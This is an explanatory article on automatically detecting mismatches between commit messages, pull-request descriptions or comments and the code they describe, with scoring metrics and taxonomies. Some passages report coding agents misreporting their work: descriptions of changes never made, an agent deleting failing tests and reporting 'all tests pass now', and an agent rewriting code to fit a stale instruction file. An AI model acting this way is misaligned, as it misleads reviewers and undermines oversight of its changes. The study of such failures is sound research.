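# Automatic detection of inconsistencies between change descriptions and code

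## Change descriptions, code and how a checker is scored

When programmers change code, they usually describe the change in ordinary language. These descriptions are sometimes wrong because programmers forget a file, describe what they meant to do instead of what they did, or edit the code again after writing the text. Automatic inconsistency detection is the attempt to catch such errors with software. A checker compares a text with the code it describes and warns when the two disagree. Researchers began with comments inside source files and have more recently turned to change descriptions. AI coding agents, which write and submit code largely on their own, now write many of these descriptions.

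### The texts and what they describe

Much of the vocabulary comes from Git, a program that records a software project's history, and GitHub, a website that hosts Git projects. A *commit* is one saved step in that history, which GitHub's glossary defines as an individual change to a file or set of files. A *diff* is the list of lines that a change adds and removes. A *commit message* is the author's short description of what a commit changes. A *pull request* is a proposal to merge changes, often from several commits, into a project's shared code. Its page shows reviewers the author's description, the commits, the results of automated tests and the diff, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*. A *changelog* is a curated list of the notable changes in each version of a program. Keep a Changelog, a published convention for writing these lists, notes that one entry often covers many commits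 and that its readers are the people who use the software. Commit messages, pull-request texts and changelog entries are all *change descriptions*.

A *code comment* is a note that a programmer leaves in the source file for human readers. A *documentation comment* explains a whole unit of code, such as a function, to the people who will use it. A function is a named piece of code that other code can call; Java programmers call it a "method". Under OpenJDK's published rules, Java tools recognise a documentation comment only if it comes immediately before the unit it documents. The Python equivalent is the docstring, which is text placed as the first statement inside the unit.

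Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, a test set for commit-message checkers, that comments and documentation generally describe a single version of the code, while a commit message describes how the code changed from one version to the next. A checker can verify the comment "waits 30 seconds" by reading the current file. To verify the message "raise the wait from 10 to 30 seconds", it also needs the old file, because the new one doesn't show that the wait used to be 10 seconds.

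Comments and commit messages therefore go wrong in different ways. An accurate comment can become false when somebody edits the code beneath it without updating the comment. *Deep Just-In-Time Inconsistency Detection Between Comments and Source Code* (Panthaplackel, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from the Apache Ignite project. A comment described the method `nodeIds()` as returning an array, but a developer changed the method to return a Set, a different kind of collection, and the comment was no longer correct. A commit message is right or wrong from the start, because the two versions of the code it describes don't change. A pull-request description may cover several commits, and the author can add more after writing it, so a description that was accurate at first can be wrong by the time the request is merged.

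### An invented example

Real changes need a good deal of context, so here is an invented one. A programmer commits a change to the part of a program that uploads files, with the message "Retry failed uploads up to 5 times and add tests". The diff touches one file, `upload.py`. A minus marks a line that the change removes and a plus marks a line that it adds:

```
-MAX_RETRIES = 1
+MAX_RETRIES = 3

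-reply = send(data, timeout=30)
+reply = send(data)
```

The message gives the retry limit as 5 and the code sets it to 3. The message promises tests, and the diff contains no test file. The diff also removes a timeout, the limit on how long the program waits for a reply, and the message leaves that out. (These are, in order, a direct mismatch, an over-promise and an under-promise.)

Each of these requires different work from a checker. It needs only the list of changed file names to find the missing tests. To catch the wrong number, it has to connect the words "up to 5 times" with a constant named `MAX_RETRIES`. To notice the timeout, it has to compare the diff against the message, rather than the message against the diff, and then judge whether the omission matters. It probably does here, since an upload with no time limit might hang forever, but most diffs contain many small edits that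 no sensible author would mention.

Whether a description is accurate also depends on which changes it covers. If a commit message says "add tests" but the programmer adds the tests in the next commit of the same pull request, the message is false, even though the same words would be true in the pull request's description.

### Why people want such checkers

A false description can first mislead reviewers, who decide whether a change may enter the project. The description shapes what they look for in the diff. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) argue in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* that reviewers depend more on the description when an AI agent wrote the code. The agent's work is largely a black box to reviewers, so they have to rely on the description to understand the change and judge whether it is correct.

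The effect can be serious. Zhang and colleagues cite the 2018 case of event-stream, a widely used JavaScript library. By their account, a commit whose message described a routine update also added a dependency (an outside package that the library would load), and that package hid code for stealing the keys to Bitcoin wallets. Because the malicious code was inside the package, a checker comparing the message with the library's own diff could at most have drawn attention to the new dependency. Someone would still have had to inspect the package to find the code.

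After the review, the description stays in the project's history, where maintainers consult it to find out why the code is as it is. A message that presents a partial bug fix as complete may stop the next person from looking further. Researchers also use these descriptions when they build datasets from project histories. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2013 study by Herzig and Zeller found that inconsistent commits add noise to up to 20% of bug fixes involving multiple changes, and that this noise can link at least 16.6% of source files to the wrong bug reports when someone trains a model to predict bugs.

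The newest reason for automatic detection is the volume of pull requests from AI agents. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) compares the descriptions of 33,596 pull requests by five agents: GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code, Devin and Cursor. All of them come from one research dataset, AIDev, and Gong and colleagues note that this part of it covers only projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), so the figure doesn't measure what agents produce across GitHub. Gong and colleagues studied 23,247 of these requests and judged a small minority of the descriptions badly out of line with the code, and these are hard to find by hand among so many.

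### Just-in-time and post hoc checking

A checker can run while somebody is making a change, or later on whatever the project contains. Panthaplackel and colleagues named these settings *just-in-time* and *post hoc*, and defined them for comments by what the checker receives. In both settings, the checker decides whether a comment C agrees with the present code M. A post hoc checker receives only C and M. A just-in-time checker also receives M_old, the code before the change, so it can compute the diff.

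The extra input narrows the search. In the `nodeIds()` case, the diff shows a change to the return type, which the comment describes. A post hoc checker could in principle catch the same error, but it would have to compare the comment with the whole method and find the relevant part without a diff. However, a diff alone does not show whether a comment has become wrong. Panthaplackel and colleagues compare this case with a change in another project, Alluxio, where a developer altered the type of a method's `key` argument. The comment on that argument was still true because it described the argument's purpose, which had not changed.

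Just-in-time checking also assumes that the comment was right before the change. If it was already wrong, the old version is a poor guide. A checker that needs a diff also will not find errors already in a project unless someone runs it on past commits. Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2026) chose the post hoc setting for *DocPrism*, a tool that compares functions with their documentation, so that they could run it on existing code without searching through past commits.

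For commit messages, the distinction is mostly one of timing. Any checker needs the diff that the message describes, and that diff remains available. According to Git's glossary, Git stores states of a project and not changes, so anyone can recompute an old commit's diff by comparing two stored states. Correcting a message, however, becomes harder with time. Before a merge, the author can simply reword the text. Git does not allow edits to what it has stored, so rewording an old message means creating a replacement commit and then replacing every later commit that builds on it.

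### Scoring a checker

Researchers score a checker by running it on descriptions and comparing its results with the right answers, which they either have already or work out afterwards. Each description is either consistent or inconsistent with the code, and the checker either flags it or lets it pass. In this field, "positive" means "flagged as inconsistent", so a positive result indicates a problem, as it usually does in a medical test. Zhang and colleagues use the word this way.

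Suppose a checker reads 100 descriptions, 20 of which are inconsistent with their code. It flags 16 of those 20 and wrongly flags 8 of the other 80.

| | Description is inconsistent | Description is consistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker flags it** | True positive (TP): 16 | False positive (FP): 8 |
| **Checker lets it pass** | False negative (FN): 4 | True negative (TN): 72 |

Flagging the upload message would be a true positive, and letting it pass would be a false negative. But a checker that also gives reasons could flag the message for the wrong one, such as claiming that the change has nothing to do with uploads. Zhang and colleagues compare only verdicts, so their score would count this as a success. Xu and colleagues are stricter and count a true positive only if their tool mentions at least one of the real inconsistencies.

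Four rates follow from the table:

| Measure | What it gives | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of warnings that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 16 / 24 = 67% |
| Recall | Share of inconsistent descriptions that the checker finds | TP / (TP + FN) | 16 / 20 = 80% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of consistent descriptions that it wrongly flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 8 / 80 = 10% |
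| Flag rate | Share of all descriptions that it flags | (TP + FP) / all | 24 / 100 = 24% |

Precision and the false-alarm rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the same 8 false alarms. The false-alarm rate is their share of the 80 consistent descriptions, which is only 10%. Precision is the share of the 24 warnings that are correct, here two-thirds, so one warning in three wastes somebody's time. The gap between the two measures depends on the base rate, the share of descriptions that really are inconsistent (here 20%), and precision falls as that share shrinks. Some papers replace the false-alarm rate with *specificity*, the share of consistent descriptions that the checker lets pass (here 90%). Specificity and the false-alarm rate always add up to 100%.

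None of these figures is enough on its own to judge a checker. A checker that flagged all 100 descriptions would have perfect recall, but a precision of 20% and a flag rate of 100%. Xu and colleagues watch the flag rate because developers who get too many alerts stop reading them and abandon the tool. *Accuracy*, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 88% in the example, but a checker that never flagged anything would still score 80%. Many papers therefore give *F1*, a single number that is high only when precision and recall are both high. It is calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.73 here.

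The measures also differ in how much work they take to obtain. The flag rate requires only a count of warnings. Precision requires somebody to examine the 24 flagged descriptions, and recall requires examining all 100, because the missed errors are among the descriptions that the checker did not flag. This is slow with real code. Xu and colleagues ran their tool on 1,991 functions and needed between 5 and 15 minutes to judge each flagged one. They labelled only the flagged functions in that set, so they could measure precision but not recall, and they measured recall on a separate, fully labelled set of 52 functions. Zhang and colleagues obtained many labelled examples with less work by having a language model rewrite accurate commit messages to make them false, so the right answers were known in advance. This makes recall easy to compute, but only for artificial errors, and a checker may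 do better or worse on the mistakes that developers actually make.

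## What counts as an inconsistency

All the scores above require knowing which descriptions are inconsistent. This is harder to decide than it sounds, and researchers use different criteria.

Zhong, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *CCISOLVER*, put the idea into a formula. CCISolver is a program that finds outdated comments on Java methods and rewrites them. Suppose a developer changes a method M into M′ and leaves its comment C alone. Then:

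Inconsistency(M, C) = 1 if f(M′) ≠ g(C), and 0 otherwise

Here f(M′) is what the changed code does and g(C) is what the comment means. One of the paper's examples comes from spring-data-mongodb, a library that connects Java programs to a database. A developer changed a method to accept a `Document` object instead of a `DBObject`, but the comment still described the input as a `DBObject`. The code's behaviour and the comment's meaning differ, so the formula gives 1.

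The formula comes with no procedure for working out f or g, so in practice a person or a model reads the code and the comment and compares them. The ≠ sign also can't be taken literally, because code nearly always does more than its comment describes, and a strict reading would make almost every comment inconsistent. Zhong and colleagues went through 600 cases in which a developer had edited a comment along with the code, and counted the old comment as inconsistent only if it contradicted the new code. They did not count it if the developer had only corrected a typo, swapped in a synonym, or added or cut information. For instance, one developer shortened "Removes the account with the primary key from the database" to "Removes the account from the database", although the longer version was not wrong.

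A commit message describes the change from M to M′, so for change descriptions the formula also needs the old code. Zhang and colleagues define an inconsistent message as one that does not accurately reflect the modifications in the diff. Their definition is also wider, explicitly including messages that omit parts of the change or misdescribe its intention. A message that leaves out half of a commit could count as consistent under the first definition but inconsistent under the second.

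### Three kinds of mismatch

Xu and colleagues sort mismatches by how the text differs from the code. Their examples are functions that their tool, DocPrism, flagged in popular open-source projects.

An *over-promise* is documentation of something that the code doesn't implement. In pandas, a Python library for data analysis, the function `set_test_mode` stores a `True` for every successful use of numexpr, a package for fast arithmetic, according to its docstring. But the function only sets a mode and empties the list of results. Another pandas function may store the values, but Xu and colleagues look only for mismatches that a reader can spot in a function and its own documentation.

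A *direct mismatch* is a logical conflict between a description and the code. In Hoppscotch, a TypeScript project, the comment on `getRootCollectionsCount` describes the result as the highest order index plus 1, but the code returns the highest order index without adding 1.

An *under-promise* is something the code does that the documentation leaves out. For example, a C++ function in Tesseract, a text-recognition program, returns the value at a given position in a list. It first moves an iterator, which marks the current place in the list, back to the beginning, but the documentation doesn't mention this. Xu and colleagues consider this a detail that callers don't need to know. They class over-promises and direct mismatches as *incorrectness*, since either probably means an error somewhere, and under-promises as *incompleteness* at most. DocPrism discards the under-promises it finds.

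In the upload commit from the previous section, the wrong retry limit is a direct mismatch, the missing tests are an over-promise, and the unmentioned timeout is an under-promise. For a change description, though, "not implemented" has to mean "not in this diff". If the project had already had upload tests before the commit, "add tests" would still be an over-promise, because the diff adds none.

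Over-promises and direct mismatches overlap. One could also describe the Hoppscotch comment as promising an addition that the code lacks. A workable rule is to call an inconsistency a direct mismatch if some line of code contradicts the text, and an over-promise if the promised code is missing. For example, `MAX_RETRIES = 3` contradicts "up to 5 times", but a description that says "add tests" when the change has none is an over-promise, because no line contradicts it.

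### Two other classifications

Zhang and colleagues had a language model falsify commit messages according to seven rules. Three rules replace the name of a function, file or component with a plausible alternative that the change doesn't touch. Another alters the operation, for example from "add" to "remove", and another alters the stated purpose. "Feature missing" leaves out a significant part of the change, and "feature adding" inserts a change that never happened.

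Gong and colleagues started from real pull requests written by AI agents. The language model GPT-5.2 drafted eight categories of inconsistency, and two annotators refined them and sorted 432 pull requests by hand. The three most common types are Phantom Changes, where the description claims changes the agent did not make; Scope Understated, where it omits significant changes; and Placeholder/Incomplete, where it consists of generic or boilerplate text.

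The table applies the classifications to invented descriptions of the upload change. The papers don't map their types onto one another, so the matches are approximate.

| Description | Xu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Gong and colleagues, three commonest types |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Raise the retry limit and add tests" (no tests in the diff) | Over-promise | Feature adding | Phantom Changes |
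| "Raise the retry limit" (silent on the timeout) | Under-promise | Feature missing | Scope Understated |
| "Add a timeout to uploads" (the diff removes it) | Direct mismatch | Operation | None of the three |
| "Raise the retry limit to 5" (the code has 3) | Direct mismatch | No rule | None of the three |
| "Raise the retry limit in `download.py`" (the diff touches `upload.py`) | Over-promise and under-promise at once | File name; function and component names work alike | Phantom Changes |
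| "Remove the timeout to save memory" (the author had another reason) | No category | Purpose | None of the three |
| "Work in progress" | No category | No rule | Placeholder/Incomplete |

All three cover changes that were described but never made and changes that were made but not described. They differ in their finer categories. None of Zhang and colleagues' rules produces a wrong number, though that is an easy mistake to make. Placeholders are an unusual kind of inconsistency because they make hardly any claim that code could contradict. Gong and colleagues tell reviewers to look out for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which may well have been true when the agent wrote it. Such a phrase counts as an inconsistency only if one thinks that a description should say what changed.

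Swapped names may also be a poor imitation of real mistakes. They account for 5,812 of the 19,967 false messages (29%) in Zhang and colleagues' finished set. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examines the claims that coding agents make while reasoning about a task, and only 11.3% of the confirmed faulty claims refer to a wrong or nonexistent object. Most are wrong about an object that exists, for instance about how a piece of code behaves. The names in such a claim are correct, so a reader has to trace the code to find the error. These claims come from an agent's reasoning, and it is a guess that its descriptions go wrong in the same way.

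### When an omission misleads

Every summary omits something. Zhang and colleagues and Gong and colleagues both reserve the charge for "significant" omissions, but neither paper defines the word.

One possible standard is whether the reader needs the missing fact, which is how Xu and colleagues excuse the Tesseract function. That depends on the reader. Someone who calls the upload function may never think about timeouts, while a reviewer would probably want to know that its timeout was removed. Xu and colleagues concede that some projects may count an under-promise as a real gap, depending on how they document their code.

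Under a narrower standard, an omission counts as an inconsistency only if the missing fact would overturn a conclusion that readers would draw from the text. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix a date-parsing bug. The agent fixes it, but also deletes two unrelated failing tests and then reports "all tests pass now" without mentioning the deletions. The report is literally true, but the user will conclude that the code now passes tests it used to fail, which is false for those two tests. The event-stream commit is misleading in a similar way, because someone who reads a description of a routine update has no reason to suspect a new outside package.

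This standard includes the reader's inferences in g(C), the meaning of the text, but people can disagree about what a text implies. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a comment described a Java method as finding annotations (labels that programmers attach to code) for a class and its superclasses. A developer then extended the search to interfaces. The method still did everything that the comment described, yet Zhong and colleagues present the old comment as inconsistent, presumably because readers would take the list to be complete. In their bank of cases that they did not count as inconsistent, the most common reason by far was that the developer had only added or removed information. Adding "or interfaces" to the comment also adds information, but here the behaviour had changed, and a reader relying on the old comment would not expect the method to search interfaces.

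### Words that overlap

Zhang and colleagues checked 700 of their falsified messages by hand, 100 for each rule, and found that six were still true, four of them from the rule that alters the operation. Typically, the model had taken a message about "updating" some code and rewritten it to describe adding or removing code. A developer could treat the two as equivalent.

Adding a line to a file updates the file, so "update" is true whenever "add" is. But if the developer only altered an existing line, "update" is true and "add" is false. A diff alone doesn't settle which happened, because it shows an altered line as one removal and one addition. In the upload example, `MAX_RETRIES = 3` appears with a plus sign, so a checker that looked only for plus signs would accept "add a retry limit", although the program already had a limit. "Update the upload code" could hardly be false of that diff,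 but it gives the reader almost no information.

Names raise the same difficulty. A commit message in Apache Weex described adding a parent to `renderObject`, but the diff assigned it to `domObject`. Zhang and colleagues label this inconsistent. When they included two worked examples in the prompt, all six language models they tested treated the two names as referring to the same thing. Deciding who is right requires knowing what the names refer to in Weex, which neither the message nor the diff explains.

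### A true action with a false purpose

A message can describe a change correctly but give the wrong reason for it. Zhang and colleagues discuss a commit to Apache Doris, a database, in which a developer removed a debugging line from a small function called `bytes_appended`. The line could make the function return 0 instead of the real number of bytes. The falsified message reads "enhance bytes_appended accuracy for improved monitoring by removing debug injection point". The diff confirms the removal, but the developer's actual reason was to fix a bug that the debugging line could cause. Zhang and colleagues therefore label the message inconsistent, but none of their prompting strategies produced that label.

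Zhang and colleagues give two arguments for the label. The weaker one is that removing a debugging line does not improve monitoring. This claim about the change's effect is open to dispute. The answer from gpt-oss-20B, one of the models, was that the function can no longer return a distorted 0, which does make its result more accurate. The stronger argument concerns the developer's motive, which Zhang and colleagues found by looking up the original commit. The diff they gave the models doesn't include the motive, so it is hard to count it as a mistake when a checker passes the message.

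Purpose claims therefore fall into two kinds. "This makes uploads faster" predicts behaviour, and a checker could in principle test it. "I did this because users complained" gives a reason for the change rather than describing behaviour, so f(M′) cannot confirm or refute it. A checker would need a bug report or a discussion thread, and if nobody wrote the reason down, only the author knows it.

### Whether the text or the code is wrong

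The ≠ in the formula is symmetric, so it doesn't show whether the code or the comment is wrong. Xu and colleagues note that without detailed knowledge of the project, nobody can tell whether the Hoppscotch function is missing an addition or its comment is mistaken. Suppose a team has three collections. If Hoppscotch numbers them from 0, the highest index is 2 and the code's count is one too low. If it numbers them from 1, the code is right and following the comment would give 4. For this reason DocPrism explains a mismatch and leaves the repair to a developer. When Zhong and colleagues move from detection to repair, they assume that the code is right, because they define repair as finding a new comment that fits the changed code.

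When a change description and its code disagree, the description will often be the one that is wrong. But if the description says an upload retries 5 times and the code retries 3 times, the programmer may have meant 5 and typed 3. Rewriting the description to match the code would then preserve the bug and remove the only trace of it.

The opposite assumption can do more damage. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on projects whose AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that coding agents read, no longer matched the code. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, rewrote existing code to fit the outdated file. In 17 of those 20 runs, the project's original tests failed once the researchers restored them. Claude Code never rewrote existing code, and Codex CLI stopped doing so once the researchers added a single sentence to steer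 agents towards the code. Agents are more likely to follow an instruction file than a commit message, since the file's purpose is to tell them what to do. But a tool that fixes inconsistencies automatically would also have to choose each time whether to change the code or the description.

### How far human judges agree

If the definition were hopelessly vague, two people applying it would often reach different verdicts. Researchers measure this with *kappa*, which corrects the judges' rate of agreement for the agreement they would reach by luck:

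kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa can be much lower than the raw agreement rate. Suppose two judges each call 20 out of 100 descriptions inconsistent. If they picked at random, both would say "inconsistent" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and "consistent" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

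Published agreement between judges is fairly high. In Xu and colleagues' paper, two authors separately judged 200 functions that DocPrism had flagged and reached a kappa of 0.737. In Zhong and colleagues' paper, two authors judged the study's 600 comments and reached 0.76 before discussing their disagreements. Gong and colleagues report 0.892 for two authors who labelled 600 pull requests as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. Because kappa depends on the number of labels and on how often each one occurs, the higher figure for pull requests doesn't show that they are easier to judge than comments.

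They do show that people who share an understanding of the task can apply that understanding with reasonable consistency. But the judges in each study were co-authors, and an outside developer might set a different threshold for what counts as an inconsistency. DocPrism had also highlighted the suspect passages for Xu and colleagues' judges and written an explanation, so they had to decide whether a reported inconsistency was real, which is easier than searching a function for errors. And since the tool had already filtered out nearly all the under-promises, the judges seldom had to decide whether an omission matters, which is the most contestable question.

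Gong and colleagues use a middle label, "partially aligned," and two judges can agree on it without agreeing that the description is inconsistent. Gong and colleagues group these descriptions with the aligned ones when counting badly misaligned pull requests, but include them when sorting inconsistencies into types.

Judges can also agree and still be wrong. Two people who saw only the Doris diff and its falsified message might well agree that the message was accurate.

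## Message quality and text similarity are different from truth

The commit message "Remove the upload timeout, because large files kept failing" is good by most published guidelines, since it gives the change and the reason for it. If the diff adds a timeout, the message is false, but a reader can't tell without looking at the diff.

Several tools score how well programmers write commit messages, or how closely a text resembles the code it describes. These scores don't measure whether the text is accurate, but they are easy to mistake for accuracy checks, partly because researchers report both in terms of precision and recall.

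### Whether a message contains a "what" and a "why"

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Commit Message?*, reviewed 46 academic papers and the top 50 Google results for "good commit message", and surveyed 30 experienced developers. About 93% of the developers agreed that a message should summarise the change and explain why it was needed. They call these What and Why, and count a message as good if it has both.

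Two authors then labelled 1,597 messages from five Java projects, with a kappa of 0.91. On average, about 56% of a project's messages had both a What and a Why, 28% lacked a Why, 12% lacked a What, and the rest had neither. So about 44% needed improvement because they lacked information, but a false message with both elements would still count among the good 56%. The labels are also lenient in places. "Fix typo a->an" passes because the reason is obvious, and a link to a bug report counts as a Why.

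Tian and colleagues used these labels to train three classifiers. Their software first replaces web addresses and the names of code elements with placeholders. BERT, a language model pretrained on ordinary English, then turns the message into a series of numbers, and a Bi-LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence in both directions, makes the decision. C-Why looks for a reason, C-What looks for a summary, and C-Good combines the two. Tian and colleagues tested them by training on nine-tenths of the messages and testing on the remaining tenth, ten times over. The table treats a deficient message as the positive case:

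| Classifier | Flags messages that lack | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Why | a Why | 76.5% | 70.9% | 84.7% |
| C-What | a What | 78.2% | 64.5% | 91.0% |
| C-Good | either one | 70.0% | 78.4% | 75.9% |

The paper's main figure for C-Good, a precision of 81.6%, measures the opposite case, the share of messages rated good that really are good.

### Checking a style guide

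*A Full-fledged Commit Message Quality Checker Based on Machine Learning* (Faragó, Färber and Petrov, 2023) starts from seven rules in a popular 2014 blog article by the programmer Chris Beams. A simple program can check the five rules about layout, such as keeping the first line to 50 characters. Another rule requires the imperative mood ("Fix the bug", not "Fixed the bug"). The hardest rule is to explain what changed and why, and to leave the how to the code.

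Their checker runs in five steps. The first two check the message's layout and mood. The next two pick out documentation edits and routine version updates, which need little explanation. The last rates the message against the what-and-why rule on a scale from 1 (violated) to 4 (satisfied). Every step except the layout check uses CodeBERT, a relative of BERT pretrained on code and descriptions of code. F1 is 97.8% for mood, 95.4% for documentation edits, 94.6% for version updates and 82.9% for the what-and-why rule. For that rule, the checker finds 82.0% of the deficient messages, and 84.1% of the messages it flags are deficient.

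People also found this rule hard to apply. Five developers who rated the same messages initially had a kappa of only 0.42, which rose to 0.72 after long discussions. The final set of 808 messages excludes those on which the raters disagreed or felt unsure, so the 82.9% applies to fairly clear cases.

The two projects also define a good message differently. Faragó and colleagues do not accept a link as a reason, because links go dead or lead to pages with no useful text. When they ran the classifier from Tian and colleagues on their own data, its F1 for deficient messages was 61.5%, down from 73.9% in the original paper. The drop probably comes partly from the different definition and partly from the wider range of projects and programming languages.

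### C-Good on security changes by AI agents

Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, retrained C-Good on its original data and ran it on 2,823 commit messages written by AI agents. The messages came from 675 security-related pull requests in the AIDev dataset. C-Good rated 70.4% of them good, with rates for individual agents ranging from 79.5% for Devin to 31.3% for OpenAI Codex.

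One annotator labelled a random sample of 339 messages to check the ratings. C-Good agreed with the annotator on 93.2% of them, with a precision of 93.8% and a recall of 84.3%. These figures are consistent only if "positive" means a deficient message. In that case, C-Good found about 91 of the 108 deficient messages and wrongly flagged about 6 of the others.

The scores are high, but the annotator recorded only whether each message included both a What and a Why. The test therefore shows that C-Good recognises these elements in agents' messages about as well as one person does. It did not compare any message with the code. An agent that writes "Sanitise file names to prevent path traversal" has supplied both elements, even if its patch sanitises nothing. Rabbi and colleagues separately scanned the code with Semgrep, a security tool, which reported new potential weaknesses in 104 of the 675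 pull requests. They did not use those results to rate the messages.

### The swap test

A classifier that reads only the commit message cannot detect that the message is false. Suppose we swap the messages of two commits with diffs d₁ and d₂ and accurate messages m₁ and m₂. If the commits do different things, both messages are now false. But the classifier's score q(m) does not depend on the diff, so the messages still score q(m₁) and q(m₂).

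Suppose a test set contains 100 accurate messages, each appearing once with its own diff and once with another message's diff. If the classifier flags 30 of the messages, it flags the same 30 in both halves. Its recall and false-alarm rate are both 30%, and its precision is 50%, the base rate. Making the classifier stricter or more lenient would change recall and the false-alarm rate equally and leave precision at 50%. More training data would not help, because the input lacks the information needed to tell the two halves apart.

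On real projects, such a classifier might still do better than chance. If careless authors write both vague messages and false ones, vagueness would be a weak sign of falsehood. But the classifier's output would depend only on style, so it would label a sentence the same way whether or not the sentence was true of the commit.

C-Good scores a message almost independently of the diff. It classifies only the message text, but the original preprocessing uses the diff to identify the names of code elements and replace them with placeholders. If the message were paired with a different diff, some names would be missing from it and would not be replaced, so the score might shift slightly. Any shift would be accidental, because Tian and colleagues trained the classifier to detect missing information, not mismatched diffs.

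Faragó and colleagues' checker also reads only the message when it judges mood, version updates and the what-and-why rule. Its documentation step also receives a count of the changed files by type (for example, three Markdown files and one Java file), which raised that step's F1 from 91.8% to 95.4%. Swapping messages between commits could change this step's answer, for instance if "Fix a typo in the manual" ended up on a commit that touched only Java files. But the step decides whether a change is documentation, not whether its message is true. Faragó and colleagues had begun to label whether messages match their code changes, and list this as future work.

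Passing the swap test is only a minimum requirement. A random swap will usually pair a message about uploads, for example, with a diff about something else, and a tool can detect that just by comparing topics. That comparison would miss most real mistakes, because a programmer who makes a mistake is usually still writing about the right topic.

### Similarity between text and code

SIDE, a measure introduced by Mastropaolo, Ciniselli and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques*, does read the code. It scores how well a one-sentence summary suits a Java method. A language model called MPNet turns the method into one list of numbers, u, and the summary into another, v. SIDE is the cosine of the angle between them:

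SIDE = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The score runs from −1 for a poor match to 1 for a close one. Each training example paired a method with the developer's summary and an unsuitable text, and the model learned to place the method nearer to the developer's summary. In 164,923 examples, the unsuitable text was a summary taken at random from another method. In another 61,001, it was a comment from inside the method that covered less than a quarter of its statements.

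Neither kind of example teaches the model to recognise a false summary on the right topic. The model can reject most random summaries by topic alone. The inner comments are on topic, but they are usually true of the lines they describe, so the model learns to give them low scores for covering too little. Mastropaolo and colleagues found that SIDE tracked human ratings of summaries better than any other measure they tried, but those ratings were for conciseness, fluency, adequacy of content and overall quality, none of which directly tests truth.

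A low SIDE score does not prove that a comment is false. *Optimizing Datasets for Code Summarization* (Vitale, Mastropaolo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an incoherent pair in which a method that collects and returns a set of features has the comment "Invoked AFTER the command is executed." The comment is useless as a summary, but it may well correctly state when the program calls the method. Vitale and colleagues used SIDE to remove such pairs from the training data of a model that writes summaries. Their strictest filter discarded about half the data with little effect on the model, but discarding the same amount at random worked almost as well.

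### Why "add" and "remove" look alike

The upload commit from earlier deletes `timeout=30` from a line in `upload.py`. "Remove upload timeout" describes this correctly, while "Add upload timeout" describes the opposite change. Mastropaolo and colleagues also tested an older measure, c_coeff, which is the share of a comment's words that closely resemble words in the code. On this commit, if the file name is counted as code, both messages score two out of three, because "upload" and "timeout" match but "add" and "remove" do not.

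Reverting a commit produces a diff with the same lines but with the plus and minus signs swapped. A measure that only counts shared words can't distinguish a commit that removes a timeout from one that restores it, even though any accurate message for one is false for the other.

A model like SIDE does more than count words and could in principle learn that the signs matter, but its design makes this difficult. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2026), which extends SIDE to Python, describes how the model encodes the code and the summary independently and only then measures the distance between them. The model never matches the word "remove" to a particular deleted line. Two messages that differ only in the verb will probably be encoded close together, and so at a similar distance from the code. Zhang and colleagues' rule for falsifying the operation in a message deliberately produces this kind of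 error. Embedding models, which compare texts as lists of numbers in this way, have also failed on agents' real pull requests.

Traditional scores for generated commit messages can also reward false messages, since they are calculated without the code. BLEU, for example, counts the words and phrases that a generated message shares with the developer's own. "Add upload timeout" gets credit for two of its three words if the developer wrote "Remove upload timeout". If the developer's message was wrong, a generated message that repeats it exactly still gets a perfect score.

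### Asking a model about the diff

*CommitSuite* (Wan, Zhao et al., 2026) replaces this comparison with five yes-or-no questions that the language model DeepSeek-V3 answers. The method is "reference-free", meaning it needs no human-written message for comparison. The model receives the generated message, the diff, any related issues or discussions, and a list of changed functions and classes.

Three of the questions resemble those of the quality classifiers: whether the message gives a reason, avoids redundancy and is logical. *Comprehensiveness* measures whether the message describes the change and covers all affected files, which would catch some under-promises. *Authenticity* measures whether the message describes only modifications that are in the code. This is close to a test for over-promises, and it makes CommitSuite the only one of these scoring methods that checks directly for a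 kind of falsehood.

Wan and colleagues compared the model's answers with labels agreed on by three developers for 300 machine-generated messages. Across all five questions, the kappa between the model and the developers was 0.849. For authenticity, they report a precision of 95.9% and a recall of 92.4%, counting authentic messages as positives. The model was less accurate at finding inauthentic messages. The published rates imply that about 49 of the 300 messages were inauthentic and that the model caught about 39 of them, a recall of 80%. It also flagged about 19 authentic messages, so only about two-thirds of the messages it flagged were inauthentic.

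The false messages may also have been easy to spot. Some of the generators in the study were older tools. One of them reuses messages from similar past commits, and the model classified only 23.8% of its messages as authentic, compared with at least 98.5% for the six large language models. Another older tool, KADEL, scored 76.1% for authenticity but only 1.7% for logicality, largely because it produced messages such as "Update" followed by a file name, which are rarely false because they contain almost no claims.

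The result for human authors is harder to believe. The model classified only 49.6% of 1,000 developer-written messages as authentic, which would mean that about half described changes that were not in the diff. It may have penalised messages that were terse, unclear or dependent on knowledge of the project. The 300 messages used to validate the model were all machine-generated, so they don't show how reliable it is on human-written messages.

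### What quality classifiers are good for

A truth checker cannot test a message that lacks a What. C-What could send such messages back to their authors and pass the rest to a tool that reads the diff. It might also catch some of the boilerplate descriptions that Gong and colleagues classify as Placeholder/Incomplete. The check would add little delay, since one of Faragó and colleagues' CodeBERT models, after optimisation, takes about 0.02 seconds per prediction on an ordinary processor. That is fast enough to prompt programmers while they type.

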